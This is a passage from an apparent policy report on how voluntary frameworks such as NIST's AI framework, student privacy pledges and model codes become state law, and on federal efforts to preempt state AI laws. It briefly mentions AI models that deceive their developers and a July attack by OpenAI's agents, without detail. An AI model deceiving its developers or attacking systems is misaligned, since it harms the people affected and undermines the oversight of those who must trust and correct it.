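Shared text causes the fewest problems on subjects that are the same everywhere, such as what federal privacy law requires. It works worse where the answer depends on which tools a district has bought, how old its pupils are and who will investigate an accusation of cheating. It also goes out of date. Chris Woolard, a senior official in Ohio's education department, said in January 2026 that he fully expected to keep revising the model, according to GovTech. A revision will not change a district's policy until the district's board votes again.

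## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ohio's school boards, like most of the legislators and regulators in the other cases, started from text that another organization had written. The table compares the main rule or rules in each case. Its "Years" column shows the number of years from the publication of the voluntary text to the first rule that drew on it.

| Case | Source text | Intermediary | Form of hardening | Main change in copying | Years | Enforcer | December 2026 |
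|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student privacy | California's 2014 law; the Student Privacy Pledge | Industry groups with edited drafts | Statute | Some states let consent lift the bans | Under 1 (Pledge to Washington's law) | Mostly attorneys general | In force in 28 states and D.C.; Pledge retired |
| Student data security | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Student Data Privacy Consortium, for contracts | Mandate in New York; contract terms elsewhere | Advice became compulsory, in one fixed edition | 6 | State officials; districts | In force |
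| Texas | NIST's Generative AI Profile | None obvious | Safe harbor | Duties in an early bill became an optional defense | 1 | Attorney general | In force |
| Colorado | NIST AI RMF | Multistate group of legislators | Mandate | Covered discrimination only | 1.3 | Attorney general | Repealed before it took effect |
| Insurance | NIST AI RMF | NAIC | Guidance | Bias testing only encouraged | 1 | Insurance commissioners | Adopted in 24 states and D.C. |
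| Frontier AI | Companies' safety frameworks | None; California's law became the template | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Companies still set their own thresholds | 2 | Attorney general in California | In force in California; New York and Illinois start in 2027 |
| Schools (Ohio) | Toolkits from non-profits | State department, policy vendor | Duty to adopt a policy | Boards added penalties and other rules | 2 | School boards | In force |

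In all seven cases a recommended practice gained some force, so the selection has the pro-innovation bias common in diffusion research. Any feature the cases share could be just as common among frameworks that no state took up. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a useful comparison because it came out a few months before NIST's framework and gained very little force.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

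The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint, a 73-page white paper, in October 2022. It sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. These systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect privacy, and come with notice and an explanation. People should also be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human.

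*Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023), by the research institute Data & Society, listed nine effects of the Blueprint as of September 2023. Four were state actions, and none of them placed a duty on a private company. California's governor told state agencies to write guidelines for their own use of generative AI. A California bill, AB 331, would have banned algorithmic discrimination but did not pass. The California legislature adopted a resolution committing itself to the Blueprint's five principles. ChatGPT generated the resolution's text, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SCR 17* (2023).

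Connecticut went furthest. The bill as proposed would have created a state AI office and a task force to write a bill of rights in line with the Blueprint, according to IAPP's *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*. The enacted version gave the work to an existing agency and kept a working group to recommend AI rules and a possible bill of rights, according to Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023). The law does impose duties on discrimination, but they apply to AI systems that state agencies use, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 23-16* (2023).

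New York legislators have tried to make the whole Blueprint binding. The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence bill of rights* (2025) would require the testing before release that the Blueprint only recommends, replacing "should" with "shall". The attorney general could collect at least three times the damage a violation caused. But the bill keeps phrases such as "whenever possible", which are better suited to a white paper than to a law with penalties. The latest action listed on LegiList's *Enacts the New York artificial intelligence bill of rights* (2025) is a committee referral in January 2026.

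MultiState's *State AI Legislation in 2024 Targets High-Risk Systems and Algorithmic Bias* describes an earlier version of that bill, along with bills in Virginia, Vermont and Oklahoma that drew on the Blueprint. The Oklahoma bill, from a Republican, listed rights for consumers but gave them no remedy if a company ignored those rights. None of these bills appears to have become law.

Florida's 2026 "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" took little from the Blueprint except its name. The bill dealt mostly with chatbots, children and AI-generated likenesses, according to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*, and it failed in the regular session. Miller (2026) reports in *Florida House again tanks AI proposal backed by Gov. DeSantis* that it failed again in April. A researcher who counted adoptions by title would have counted the bill as a success for the Blueprint until it failed in the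 House.

The Blueprint's political label probably helps explain why NIST's framework did so much better. California's resolution endorsed "President Biden's vision for safe AI", a phrase a Republican legislature would hardly copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that NIST's framework outlasted the repeal of President Biden's AI order because it is a standard and not a rule, but the Blueprint was not a rule either, so the label probably mattered more. NIST's framework also describes things a company can do and document, such as keeping an inventory, while the Blueprint describes what people are entitled to. A drafter can offer a company legal protection for following a procedure much more easily than for respecting a right.

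Some of the Blueprint's content did become law by other routes. The California committee thought the human alternative might be the most controversial principle, because a human reviewer costs more than software. Yet Colorado's replacement act requires human review where commercially reasonable, along with notice and reasons. Nobody has shown that these duties came from the Blueprint, and federal credit law already required lenders to explain refusals.

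### Definitions travel more faithfully than duties

The Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination spread further than its principles. The definition covers "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavor people because of a protected trait. According to Data & Society, AB 331 adapted its definition from a presidential order that followed the Blueprint. New York's bill copies the core of the Blueprint's definition and adjusts the list of traits to include, for example, military status and a prior arrest record.

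Colorado's 2024 act defined algorithmic discrimination much as the Blueprint did, but with "unlawful" in place of "unjustified". Suppose a lender's software rejects more veterans than other applicants for no good reason, and no existing law forbids the difference. The Blueprint's wording could cover the lender but Colorado's would not, so the definition in the binding law was narrower than the one in the voluntary framework.

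The insurance case also supports the claim, since the NAIC adopted NIST's definition of an AI system almost whole but turned NIST's recommendation to evaluate bias into encouragement. The conference paper *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* likewise found that states copied little from one another, and that what they did copy was mostly definitions.

Frontier AI is the clearest case against the claim that definitions are easier to copy than duties, since New York copied California's main duty almost word for word. Student privacy is a mixed case, because Arkansas kept California's bans in a weaker form and garbled a definition. The claim holds best when a legislature first turns a framework into law. A drafter can copy a definition unchanged, but must add a responsible party, a deadline and a penalty to turn a recommendation into a duty. Once one legislature has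 added those, the next can copy the duty as easily as the definition.

### Ready text matters more than a framework's quality

In the insurance, school and Colorado cases, officials could work from text that others had already written. Insurance commissioners had a finished bulletin to sign, and Colorado's legislators had a draft from the multistate group. In state guidance for schools, TeachAI's template appears far more often than NIST's framework. School districts can also reuse contracts, since a second district can join the first one's agreement by signing a page.

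But that group's draft failed in Connecticut in the same spring. Other ready-made texts also did poorly, including the three model AI bills that Pham and colleagues compared with 1,804 real ones. Four bills resembled the model from ALEC, a conservative group, and all four came from states where no bill resembled either of the other two models. Four bills are limited evidence, but they suggest that legislators take text from organizations they already trust. The NAIC's bulletin had an advantage that no outside group's model bill has, because the NAIC's members are the commissioners themselves.

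New York's school security rule counts against the claim. Its education department had no ready-made regulation and spent years consulting before it chose a federal framework, so it seems to have chosen the framework for its quality.

The claim that ready-to-use text matters more than quality is hard to test because nobody has ranked these frameworks by how much harm they prevent. Such text clearly speeds adoption in some settings, but whether governments would choose a worse framework with it over a better one without it remains a guess.

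### Rewards survive better than mandates

Texas's safe harbor is in force and Colorado's mandate is gone, which is limited evidence that safe harbors last longer than mandates. Ohio's 2018 defense for companies with a cybersecurity program is better evidence because it has lasted longer.

However, most of the mandates in the table have survived too. New York has required its schools and their vendors to align with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework since 2020. California's student privacy bans are more than a decade old. Colorado extended its risk-program rule for insurers in 2025, a year before it repealed the general one. Montana's duty for AI in critical infrastructure also survives. The Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) lists the act containing that duty, along with the Texas act, among laws meant to encourage AI development.

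When Colorado repealed the 2024 act's duties, it also repealed the affirmative defense that the act offered as a reward. Such a defense is useful only to someone who could be sued, so this kind of reward depends on liability elsewhere in the law.

Removing mandates from a bill does not guarantee that it will pass. Connecticut state senator James Maroney's AI bill lost its main mandates in 2025 but still failed. MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* reports that, even with those mandates gone, the governor worried that the state would be "stricter and broader than most".

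The number and variety of organizations a rule covers seem to be better predictors of whether it lasts. The mandates that lasted apply to insurers, school vendors or a handful of AI developers. Colorado's applied to large employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals, which gave all of them a reason to lobby.

### Regulators copy more closely than legislatures

The law firm Quarles counted 24 adoptions of the insurance bulletin by March 2025 with "little to no material changes" (*Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, 2025). Legislatures in many states, by contrast, reworked California's student privacy law. Wyoming's education department copied TeachAI's template, while West Virginia's and Utah's adapted it.

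But the insurance bulletin added no duties, so regulators had little reason to change it. Building codes are a better test because they are binding, and both legislatures and regulators adopt them.

The International Code Council (ICC), a non-profit, writes most of the model codes and revises them every three years. A state or city incorporates a code by reference, meaning its law names the code and prints only the local amendments. A builder therefore has to read the ICC's text alongside the amendments. Oklahoma's *Adopted Building Codes*, for example, provides the amendments and refers readers elsewhere for the codes. According to the American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map*, every state has adopted at least one ICC code in some form.

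This method produces an exact copy no matter who does the copying, and it makes every change visible. Anyone can look up what Oklahoma changed, but a reader has to compare Arkansas's student privacy law with California's line by line to find the consent clause that Arkansas added.

Amendments spread through their own intermediaries. The National Association of Home Builders tries to influence the model codes while the ICC is writing them. When it loses, it gives its state and local branches prepared amendments in its *Code Adoption Kits*. The industry's marked-up copy of California's student privacy bill, found in Oregon's files, served the same purpose.

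How much a city may change a building code depends on the state. The American Concrete Institute's *State Code Development* describes three common rules: no local amendments, stricter amendments only, or amendments in either direction. A 2022 comparison by St. Louis REALTORS illustrates the effect. Pittsburgh and St. Louis both sit among many small municipalities, but Pennsylvania's statewide code keeps the rules around Pittsburgh consistent, while those across St. Louis County vary and are often older. Real estate agents have an interest in uniform rules, and two regions are a small sample. Still, the contrast suggests that uneven rules come less from having many small governments than from the lack of a common text above them. This also describes Ohio's school districts fairly well.

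The legal instrument seems to matter more than the type of body that adopts it. New York's legislature copied California's frontier law very closely, while insurance regulators in Colorado and New York wrote their own rules.

### Hardening can be reversed

Colorado's repeal of its 2024 act shows that a binding rule can be reversed. The act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time". It is the only rule in the table to have been repealed, and it had not yet taken effect, so companies had not built programs that they would have to dismantle and no consumer lost a protection already in use. Repealing an older rule would probably be harder.

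Rules that adopt an outside text can also lose force as that text ages. For building codes, the International Code Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026) lists Wyoming on the 2024 editions, West Virginia mostly on the 2018 editions and American Samoa on a code from 1964. Some entries may be out of date because not every government reports its adoptions.

States sometimes slow the updates deliberately. The ICC complained around 2019 that Minnesota already limited itself to one update every six years and was considering a further hurdle. If a state with such a limit adopted a 2024 edition in 2026, its builders would be following a text two editions old by 2032, because the ICC would have published new editions in 2027 and 2030. Neither the ICC nor builders are neutral judges of the right pace, since the ICC sells the codes and builders pay for the changes.

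New York's schools had the same problem when NIST replaced the edition of the Cybersecurity Framework that their regulation named. AI frameworks could become outdated faster than building codes. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers can weaken their own obligations by rewriting their frameworks, without a vote by anyone.

### Learning, imitation and competition

Competition best explains the frontier laws, with some bargaining in New York, and it probably helped California's student privacy law to spread after 2015.

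Ohio's mandate is coercion in Shipan and Volden's sense, but it only required school districts to have a policy and left the content to them. New York's security rule is vertical diffusion without coercion, because NIST could not compel the state to use its framework.

Imitation fits the Colorado case better than learning does, because the legislators worked from a colleague's bill that no state had yet enacted. The Texas case is less clear. *AI Policy Contagion*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of such laws, counts Texas among the states that took up Colorado's model, but the Texas legislature then dropped most of that model while Colorado was struggling to amend its own act. Texas legislators may have learned from Colorado's political trouble, or they may equally have responded to lobbying at home or to the threat of federal action. They could not have learned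 how the Colorado act worked in practice, because it never took effect.

Student privacy offers a longer record but not much better evidence. The first states to copy California's law did so before it took effect. Later states had more time to watch, but all 28 acted before anyone had enforced it. They could have seen that school software companies stayed in business, but not whether companies that broke the law would be caught.

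Insurance commissioners adopted the text too quickly to have learned from one another's results. Imitation does not quite explain their adoption either, because many of them had helped to write the text. The best explanation may be a shared interest in common examinations, though its influence would be hard to separate from that of professional habit.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* concludes that state education departments learn from each other, based on citations between states. Of the 61 citations, 49 point to another state's AI guidance and 12 to other material, such as policy templates. The citations show that officials knew of other states' work, but learning would require them to look at what happened in those states' classrooms. Washington's guidance might be popular because it works, because it came early or because a colleague recommended it, and a citation doesn't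 show which.

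## Federal override and the strategies open to each side

A valid federal law displaces, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. None of these attempts had displaced a state law by December 2026, and the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would let states keep stricter rules.

### Floors and ceilings

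Congress can set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed. For example, California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. If Congress set a floor of seven days, California's developers would have to report within seven days and the 72-hour rules would remain in force. If seven days were a ceiling, the 72-hour rules would be invalid too. A moratorium is a ceiling that stops the states from acting without setting any federal rule.

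Under a federal floor, it can be hard to decide which of two rules is stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with the California and New York laws. The draft is broader than the state laws because it counts safety incidents even if nobody is harmed, but narrower because it leaves out models that deceive their developers. A judge who compared whole laws might reach a different answer from one who compared them clause by clause.

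Judges also decide how far a federal law overrides state law when Congress is unclear. They have traditionally assumed that state law stays in place unless Congress plainly meant otherwise, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court held that the presumption does not apply to statutes that expressly preempt state law, so the exact wording of a preemption clause matters a great deal.

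### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules bar provisions that are not mainly about the budget from such bills. To get around this, the Senate Commerce Committee turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that June.

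The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart. By November Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not enact it.

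### The executive order

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three objections to state AI laws: differing laws are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some laws push ideological bias into AI models; and some regulate business outside the state's borders.

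| What the order called for | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Created in January; the department has joined one suit and supported another |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws by March 11 | Apparently not published |
| Rules denying some broadband money to states with such laws | States were still waiting for guidance in late September |
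| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | Proposed in July, with no final version yet |
| A proposal for a national AI law | Four pages of recommendations in March |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. State AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, says the Justice Department's task force can argue that a state law burdens commerce between states more than the Constitution allows, or that existing federal rules already override it. Neither argument has led to a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before any court ruled on it. In August the department supported xAI in a second suit, over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk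 in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) describes the department's newer task force, which coordinates enforcement against people who misuse AI.

The funding condition is coercion in Shipan and Volden's sense. So was the threat to withhold highway money over drinking ages, but Congress made that threat itself. In a March letter, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) argued that the executive branch may not withhold broadband money that Congress has already appropriated. The condition covers only the broadband money a state does not spend on building networks. An official at NTIA, the agency in charge, said it would target only a handful of state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*). On September 4, NTIA said further guidance was not coming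 soon (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Senators were still pressing for it at the end of the month (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a law like Colorado's AI act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. But Colorado had repealed the duties this theory seems to target almost seven weeks before the commissioners voted on July 1 to seek comment. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no power to preempt state law at all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court might give the FTC's reading some weight, but a policy statement is guidance and does not bind a state.

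Informal pressure may have achieved more. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills it disliked. The frontier bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska all seem to have failed that year. Most state AI bills fail anyway, so it would be wrong to credit the calls with all three failures. Still, the White House needs no legal authority to make such calls, and they leave nothing for a court to review.

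### The bills in Congress

The first serious federal proposals of 2026 combined new duties with limits on state law. The draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office defended a single national standard by saying that state attorneys general would help enforce it, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)).

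The two introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that it closely followed California's SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same duty to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework. The bill also went further. It would have required a company's framework to incorporate widely accepted best practices, while SB 53 only requires the company to describe how it does so. Federal officials would have set minimum requirements for frameworks and could have suspended a dangerous model. Fines would have reached $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and audit rules, and ten times that for defying an order to suspend or restrict a model.

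In exchange, states could not have imposed "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. But a judge might have read "new" to exempt laws already on the books.

This ceiling would have been stricter on paper than any of the state laws it displaced. Its critics worried about timing and later changes. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that preemption would start immediately and had no end date, while the private auditing system would take years to build (ARI). Charlie Bullock of LawAI weighed similar trade-offs in the earlier draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing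 as written.

The ceiling then disappeared from the House bills. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published a revision that would preempt only weaker state laws, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The same day, three representatives outlined the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, called "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

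Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the third bill, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

A ceiling could still return. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would make developers design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. They had not published its text. A floor is more likely to pass Congress after Democrats take control in January, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override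 his veto.

### The case for state laws

Supporters of state laws argue that states can test rules before the whole country adopts them and that state action pushes Congress to act. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has opposed each federal move for a year. In a September letter from ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for a strong federal floor. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general who want Congress to regulate AI development immediately. This request from state officials fits the second argument.

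The first argument has little support so far, because states have mostly copied AI rules before those rules took effect. SB 53 did produce one useful result when California decided that the July attack by OpenAI's agents was not a reportable incident. But the Great American AI Act had already dropped the actual-harm requirement in June, so its drafters cannot have learned to do so from the attack.

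States have clearly influenced the wording of federal bills, but it is less certain how much they added to the urgency. Bullock traces the change of mood in Washington to Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Congress probably came to want a law because of such events and drew on California for the wording.

### The case against a patchwork

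R Street, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the White House argue that state laws are forming a costly and confusing patchwork. R Street adds that the worst ideas are "contagious". FAI's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) concedes that most of the 1,000 or so bills of 2025 were harmless, but argues that 2026 brought many substantive ones, with several competing approaches to each subject.

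The complaints about contagion and a patchwork are partly at odds, because if states copied one another closely, a company could comply with all their laws at once. This is roughly the case for frontier AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the California, New York and Michigan bills shared the same central requirement, a published safety protocol. In other fields, researchers have found little copied text, which supports FAI's complaint about variety and weakens R Street's about contagion.

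Colorado's act, R Street's main example of contagion, did not spread as law either. Brookings found bills closely modeled on it in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland, and all three died in committee. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports that no state enacted a comparable law in 2025 and that 19 bills on high-risk systems never got past introduction. R Street's argument about timing is stronger. R Street describes a California rule on labeling AI content that other states took up before Governor Newsom asked his own legislature to fix it.

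There is much less evidence on cost. R Street Institute calls state mandates costly without giving a figure, and nobody seems to have measured how much the differences between state AI laws cost companies. The extra cost of complying with a second or third frontier law is probably modest, because a developer can meet all three states' framework and reporting requirements by writing one framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours. New York also requires an ownership statement and Illinois a yearly audit, but neither conflicts with California's law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so even the audit may not add much burden.

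The order's concern for start-ups also applies poorly to these frontier laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. It applies better to chatbot laws, because R Street describes many of them, each with its own definitions and compliance rules, and a small company could easily fall under several. A federal ceiling on chatbot rules would therefore reduce compliance work more than a ceiling on frontier rules would, though the order exempts child safety laws, which many chatbot rules resemble.

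### Framework authors: principle or clause

People who write voluntary frameworks have to decide whether to write text that a legislature could enact. Flexible text can suit both a hospital and a bank, and companies will help write it because it binds nobody. NIST chose flexible text, and states including Colorado and Texas have cited its framework. But flexible text leaves someone else to decide what the law requires.

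Suppose a non-profit is writing advice on AI systems that screen job applicants. It could publish a principle:

- Employers should regularly evaluate their hiring systems for unfair outcomes.

Or it could publish a clause:

- An employer that uses an AI system to rank or reject applicants shall calculate, at least once every 12 months, the share of men and the share of women selected, and shall keep the results for four years.

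An employer interviews 60 of 200 male applicants and 30 of 200 female applicants. Under the clause, it has to record interview rates of 30 percent for men and 15 percent for women. Under the principle, it might test only whether the system predicts job performance and still truthfully report that it had evaluated the system. States would probably treat the two texts differently.

| What a state does with the text | Likely result for the principle | Likely result for the clause |
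|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A duty to evaluate "reasonably", which a court has to interpret | A dated duty, perhaps with small employers exempt |
| Safe harbor | A defense that a written policy might satisfy | A defense that requires the yearly figures |
| Duty to disclose | A general sentence on a website | The two rates, or an admission that there are none |
| Regulators' guidance | Encouragement to test | A question on an examiner's form |

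The clause also has drawbacks. An employer could replace its software the day after the yearly test and stay in compliance for almost a year without testing the new software, while "regularly" would arguably require a new test. Colorado's 2024 act required a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial change, and the non-profit could borrow that rule. The clause would also attract opponents sooner. ZwillGen expected bias testing to be among the federal government's targets, and the Justice Department attacked Colorado's duty to correct disparities. A duty that stops at counting is less exposed to federal challenge, but employers who were happy to advise on a principle may leave once the text looks like a bill.

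The non-profit should probably publish both the principle and the clause, with the clause in a separate annex. If it publishes only the principle, the first person to turn it into a clause may be a lobbyist, much as an industry markup seems to have shaped Arkansas's student privacy law. The annex should mark the words the clause's effect depends on, here "shall", "12 months" and "men and women", and explain what a state loses by changing them. It could leave blanks for local details, as the insurance commissioners did. A legislature could still weaken the clause, but the change would be easier to notice.

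### Legislators: mandate, reward or disclosure

Of the three approaches, only a mandate reaches companies that would not volunteer. It also gives them the most reason to fight, and Colorado's repeal suggests keeping the list of regulated businesses short. Rewards are easier to pass, but they are worth little where nobody can sue. Utah included one in a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which gives suppliers an affirmative defense if they maintain a governance policy, according to Gluck and colleagues. Disclosure was the most common safeguard in the laws they reviewed. It costs companies little, but it can leave individuals to protect themselves by reading notices, a common criticism of privacy law.

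A legislator who names an outside framework must also choose between a reference to a fixed edition, which goes out of date, and one that updates automatically, like the one in Texas, which lets others change the law. A reasonable compromise is to name an edition and let an agency adopt later ones after public comment. The agency then needs a deadline, or it may fall behind as New York's education department did.

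Both sides of the patchwork dispute lack evidence, and review dates would help. A legislature could order an agency to report after three years on what companies spent and what violations it found, then vote on whether to renew the law. But companies may put off spending on a rule that might lapse, and their lobbyists would get a second chance to defeat it. A reporting duty without an expiry date would avoid most of these problems, though legislators could ignore the report.

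Legislators who fear that federal law will cap state rules can look to the kinds of law that preemption clauses usually exempt. The July version of the FRONTIER Act preserved generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing. R Street complains that some states already attach child safety provisions to frontier bills to get around the executive order. Relying on the exemption for generally applicable laws is risky because, as the law and policy site Just Security explains, courts would have to decide whether a law singles out AI. California's unfair competition law, which the state used to sue OpenAI, plainly does not single out AI, but a statute that mentions only automated decisions might.

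### Regulators and districts: shared text

Insurance commissioners and school districts can act without a new statute, through bulletins, model policies and shared contracts. These tools are quick and inexpensive, and they are the ways of making voluntary frameworks binding that federal preemption is least likely to reach. The FRONTIER Act's exception for purchasing would have covered a school's contract with a software vendor. Insurance has separate protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which generally keeps a federal law from overriding state insurance rules unless that law deals specifically with insurance.

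Shared text spreads one author's mistake to everyone who signs it. A district that adopts a template should at least budget for checking its local provisions and its vendors. The bulletin only encourages insurers to measure unequal treatment, so a commissioner who wants them to do it would do better with a binding regulation like Colorado's, though adopting one takes longer and meets more opposition.

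### Opponents: narrow, delay, preempt or replace

Opponents of a state rule have done best by narrowing it. Texas's legislature turned a list of duties into a few bans, most of which require intent, and companies won exceptions to student privacy laws in several states. Narrowing works because it lets legislators claim a success, but it also leaves in place a law that a later legislature can strengthen.

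Delaying a law takes little effort, and in Colorado it gave opponents time to win a repeal. But companies covered by a delayed law still worry about it and have to decide whether to prepare. Legislators could also strengthen the law if something goes wrong in the meantime.

Preemption would settle the matter in every state at once, but it has the worst record of the four strategies. Companies that lobbied for it now also risk having to follow both federal and state rules. The House drafts of June and July 2026 offered a ceiling on state rules in exchange for federal duties, but by November the House bills had dropped the ceiling and kept the duties. Threatening preemption can also speed up state action, much as North Carolina's localities hurried to pass smoking rules before a deadline.

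The last option is to offer a rival model bill. ALEC has collected its model bills in a State AI Policy Toolkit, and R Street recommends the Right to Compute act that Montana passed. Legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Dakota and South Carolina have considered versions of it. R Street objects to AI policy spreading from state to state, yet it is promoting this act for other states to adopt. That is fair for a think tank to do, and a better bill can improve a debate that would otherwise have only one draft. But a legislature can amend or repeal its own statutes, so a Right to Compute act restrains agencies and city councils more reliably than it restrains later legislatures.
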